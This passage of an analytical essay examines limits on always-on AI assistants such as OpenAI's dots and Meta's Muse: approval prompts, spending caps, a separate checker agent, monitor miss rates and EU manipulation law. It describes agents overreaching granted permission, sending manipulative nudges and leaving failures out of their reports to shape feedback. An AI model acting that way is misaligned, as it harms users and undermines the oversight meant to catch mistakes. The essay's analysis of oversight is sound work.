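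Both companies rely on the user to approve each purchase. Dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which hides the card number from the dot and the shop. OpenAI built it with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Muse can pay through Link, a Stripe service that creates a single-use card number. A dot can also use a card saved on a shop's website, again with the user's approval. Users can also write a budget into their instructions, though Tom's Guide suggests telling the dot that a $100 budget for a coffee maker isn't permission to buy one.

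Users can adjust the rest with written rules. OpenAI's Custom Rules sort actions into those a dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* lists changing a password and permanently deleting data among the actions that need the user's explicit consent. An instruction in plain language is a weaker limit than removing a tool, because it works only if the system interprets it as the user meant it, and a dot told to keep medical letters private can still read them.

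Meta adds a second agent, Sentinel, on the same virtual computer as Muse. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and that Sentinel asks the user when necessary. In principle, Sentinel can stop an action even if something has gone wrong with Muse.

### The subscription under each limit

In the example of the video subscription, each limit stops a different part of what could go wrong.

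| Limit | Harm it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | A nudge about the price at 11 p.m. | The same nudge at 9 a.m., or a silent cancellation at 11 p.m. |
| Read-only initiative | Any unasked cancellation or sign-up | A misleading message that leads the user to cancel |
| No access to the video account | A cancellation through the account | A cancellation by email, if the assistant may send mail |
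| Spending limit of $0 | A paid subscription to the rival | The cancellation, which costs nothing to make |
| Rule: "never cancel a service" | A cancellation, if the model follows the rule | A move to a cheaper plan without the daughter's series |
| Approval of each cancellation | A cancellation the user hasn't heard about | One the user approves without learning that the old rate will go |
| Separate check | A cancellation that breaks a rule | A permitted cancellation that the user regrets |

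The spending limit helps least in this case, because it caps money going out, and cancelling a service reduces that. Read-only initiative helps most, because the assistant can't cause the loss without first persuading the user. But it also prevents useful work. A read-only assistant could find the $300 price drop on the television but couldn't file the refund claim, so many users will want to allow more.

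Once they do, approval becomes the main protection, and it depends on how carefully people read requests.

### How often people say yes

The best figures come from programmers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. The rate alone doesn't show whether users were rubber-stamping requests. If seven in every hundred requests are bad, a user who reads all of them will approve 93%, but so will a user who approves nearly everything unread and rejects seven harmless requests that came at an annoying moment.

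Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published a month earlier, found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step. People who dislike handing over control may also give up early, which could account for some of the difference.

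Watching for trouble is a reasonable way to supervise a program that is editing code on the screen. It works less well for a personal assistant, which does much of its work while the user is asleep or at the office. A user who stops approving each of the assistant's steps may be giving up the only review its work gets.

Matt Robb's keyboard sale shows how a single approval can cover more than the user intended. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Muse drafted a reply containing the pickup address, and Robb chose "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He expected Muse to check with him again before using the reply, but it sent the address to everyone who made an offer. Robb later worked out that he had permitted Muse to share it.

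Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., had a similar surprise when the Mac version of Muse read his text messages. He was sure he had refused access. David Singleton, a Meta executive, answered that the feature is opt-in, implying that Aten had switched it on. Aten replied that a design that surprises people like this is bad even if they did click the button. As in the earlier case, a log would record valid permission even though the user didn't know what he had permitted.

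### Fewer requests or weaker review

In October 2026, Embiricos said that people had criticized the cautious early settings, under which dots constantly asked for permission, and that OpenAI would adjust them. On 2 December, OpenAI said that dots had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", and that they still check before important actions.

OpenAI may have removed pointless requests, in which case users will read the remaining ones more carefully. Less favourably, dots may now treat more actions as covered by an old permission, so that users review less of what happens. Both could be true, and an example with invented numbers shows what decides between them.

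A dot would make 100 requests in a month. Twenty are for new kinds of action, and four of those are mistakes. The other 80 resemble something the user has approved before, and r of those are mistakes too. A user who faces all 100 is tired and catches 30% of the mistakes. A user who faces only the 20 new requests catches 80%. The number of mistakes that get through is:

asking about everything = 0.7 × (4 + r)

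asking only about new actions = (0.2 × 4) + r

If two of the 80 familiar requests are mistakes, asking less reduces the mistakes that get through from 4.2 to 2.8. If ten are mistakes, it raises them from 9.8 to 10.8. The break-even point is between six and seven. So the change helps only if the system rarely confuses a new action with one the user has approved. Robb's case is an example of that confusion. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate. A useful figure would be how often users reverse or complain about actions that dots no longer ask about.

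Tuning for convenience would tend to push r up. Suppose a user tells a dot to cancel a free trial. The dot could apply that instruction to only that trial, to all free trials, or to any service the user seldom opens. Each broader interpretation leads to fewer requests and therefore fewer complaints about them.

OpenAI's guidance for its models leaves room for such changes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, points out that users can now override the principle "Control and communicate side effects", which used to belong to the top level that users can't change. According to an AI model that thezvi consulted, this made no practical difference because users could already authorize such effects. Even so, a user's permission can now override the principle, and a system could interpret that permission too broadly.

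This kind of tuning can't undo a limit that removes a tool, because a model can't start using software it doesn't have. But the company can add the software later, so even a firm limit lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In October Embiricos said that OpenAI was in advanced talks with payment processors, and by December dots could check out in online shops. OpenAI announced the change and requires approval for each purchase, so it didn't break a promise.

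Companies can also adjust the screens where users grant access. If people who let the assistant send email renew more often, a company that tests screens to maximize renewals will favour the one that gets more users to agree, perhaps one with a large "allow always" button. There is no public evidence that Meta chose its buttons this way, but doing so would only require an ordinary A/B test.

### Who holds the switch

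OpenAI builds dots, runs their cloud computers and designs the checks on their actions. Meta does the same for Muse and Sentinel. Running Sentinel separately from Muse is a sensible protection if a malicious web page takes control of Muse or the model makes a mistake, but it doesn't protect users if Meta decides that both should interrupt less.

A second model that checks an agent's actions also misses things. When Anthropic added an automatic checker to Claude Code in March 2026, it tested the checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The checker missed 17% of them and wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker, which helps keep the agent from talking it into approving something, but the checker still belongs to Anthropic.

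Muting Meta's assistant Muse on a phone silences its alerts, but its computer in Meta's cloud keeps working. The closest thing to an outside control over that work is the ability to limit access at the services it connects to. A person can withdraw an app's access to Gmail through their Google account, and a bank can block a card. But if the assistant signs in through a browser with the user's password, the visit may look ordinary to the service, and the user has to change the password to shut the assistant out. When Muse works on Facebook or Instagram, Meta owns both the assistant and the service, so this control isn't independent of Meta.

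Operating systems matter more when an assistant runs on the user's own computer, as Muse's Mac app does. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes changes that Apple was testing in November. When a user adds an app to the list of apps that can read the whole disk, the default button now offers a choice of folders. To grant full access, the user has to confirm each type of data separately and enter a password, and the settings then show a permanent warning sign. The app can't find out which folders the user has allowed, which makes it harder for a company to pester users who allowed only a few.

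Tsai criticizes the design because apps can't request the folders they need and have to send users through the settings by hand. Permissions that users granted earlier also stay in force, and Apple, which has its own assistant, gains if rival assistants are awkward to set up. The design still has the advantage that Meta can't adjust the settings screen.

### What the law says about manipulation

The European Union has two rules that deal with influence itself. One is Article 5 of the AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort a person's behaviour, or does distort it, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or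 be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The ban may still apply to a company even if nobody planned the manipulation. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban mention systems that pick up manipulative techniques because training on human feedback can be gamed, which is close to what Williams and colleagues produced in their experiments. But the ban requires significant harm, which would exclude many everyday cases. For the message about the rent that hurries the user into cancelling, a regulator would have to show that the message impaired the user's judgement and that losing an old rate is a significant harm. The second would be hard to argue.

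Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or stop them from choosing freely. The ban applies even without significant harm. Its examples include making a service harder to leave than to join, and asking again for a choice the user has already made. By that last standard, an assistant that keeps requesting the same permission looks like a nuisance, which supports the favourable reading of OpenAI's change.

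However, a private assistant does not fit the Act's definition of a platform well, and Article 25 does not apply where EU consumer law already does. That law covers any business dealing with consumers and prohibits leaving out information they need for a purchase. It might cover an assistant that recommended the rival service for a fee without mentioning the old rate.

Rules written for agents are newer and less binding. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI that advises organizations to limit what agents can access and to decide which steps need a person's approval. It also warns that people come to trust automated systems too much, and suggests checking whether human oversight still works.

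California's SB 243, which took effect the same month, is binding but covers only companion chatbots and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An early version would also have banned unpredictably timed rewards that encourage more use. Lawmakers removed that ban, which came closest to regulating engagement tuning directly, and kept the break reminder, which can be enforced by measuring time.

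### Influence inside permitted messages

A user could set every limit in the table and still receive a message that hints at "something odd" with a subscription to get them to open the chat, because the assistant needs only permission to message the user. Sentinel and Custom Rules check actions, so they probably wouldn't stop the assistant from influencing the feedback it receives by leaving failures out of its reports.

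Advertising could enter the same way. OpenAI has not ruled out ads in dots, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*, though a spokesperson said the company doesn't use information from dots to target ads. Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on dots, told reporters that his own dot suggests a family outing each Sunday. If a café paid to be included in these suggestions, a dot could recommend it even with read-only access and a spending limit of zero. Analyst Debra Aho Williamson expects ads aimed at AI agents from 2027 and thinks OpenAI should have to disclose the incentives behind them.

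Approval requests are easier to constrain than other messages, because software can fill in part of them. Tom's Guide recommends a rule that the dot state the full cost, any recurring charges and whether the action can be reversed. A company could enforce this with a form that takes those facts from the user's accounts and shows an "approve" button only once they are filled in. The assistant could still choose which actions to propose and when, and add its own sentence above the form.

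The same method could cover all unasked messages if the company allowed only fixed templates, such as "[Service] has gone from [old price] to [new price]". That would remove most of the opportunity for persuasion, and anyone could check the result. But the assistant would be little more than a notification system, and couldn't tell the user that the daughter watched on Friday unless someone had anticipated this and included a field for it.
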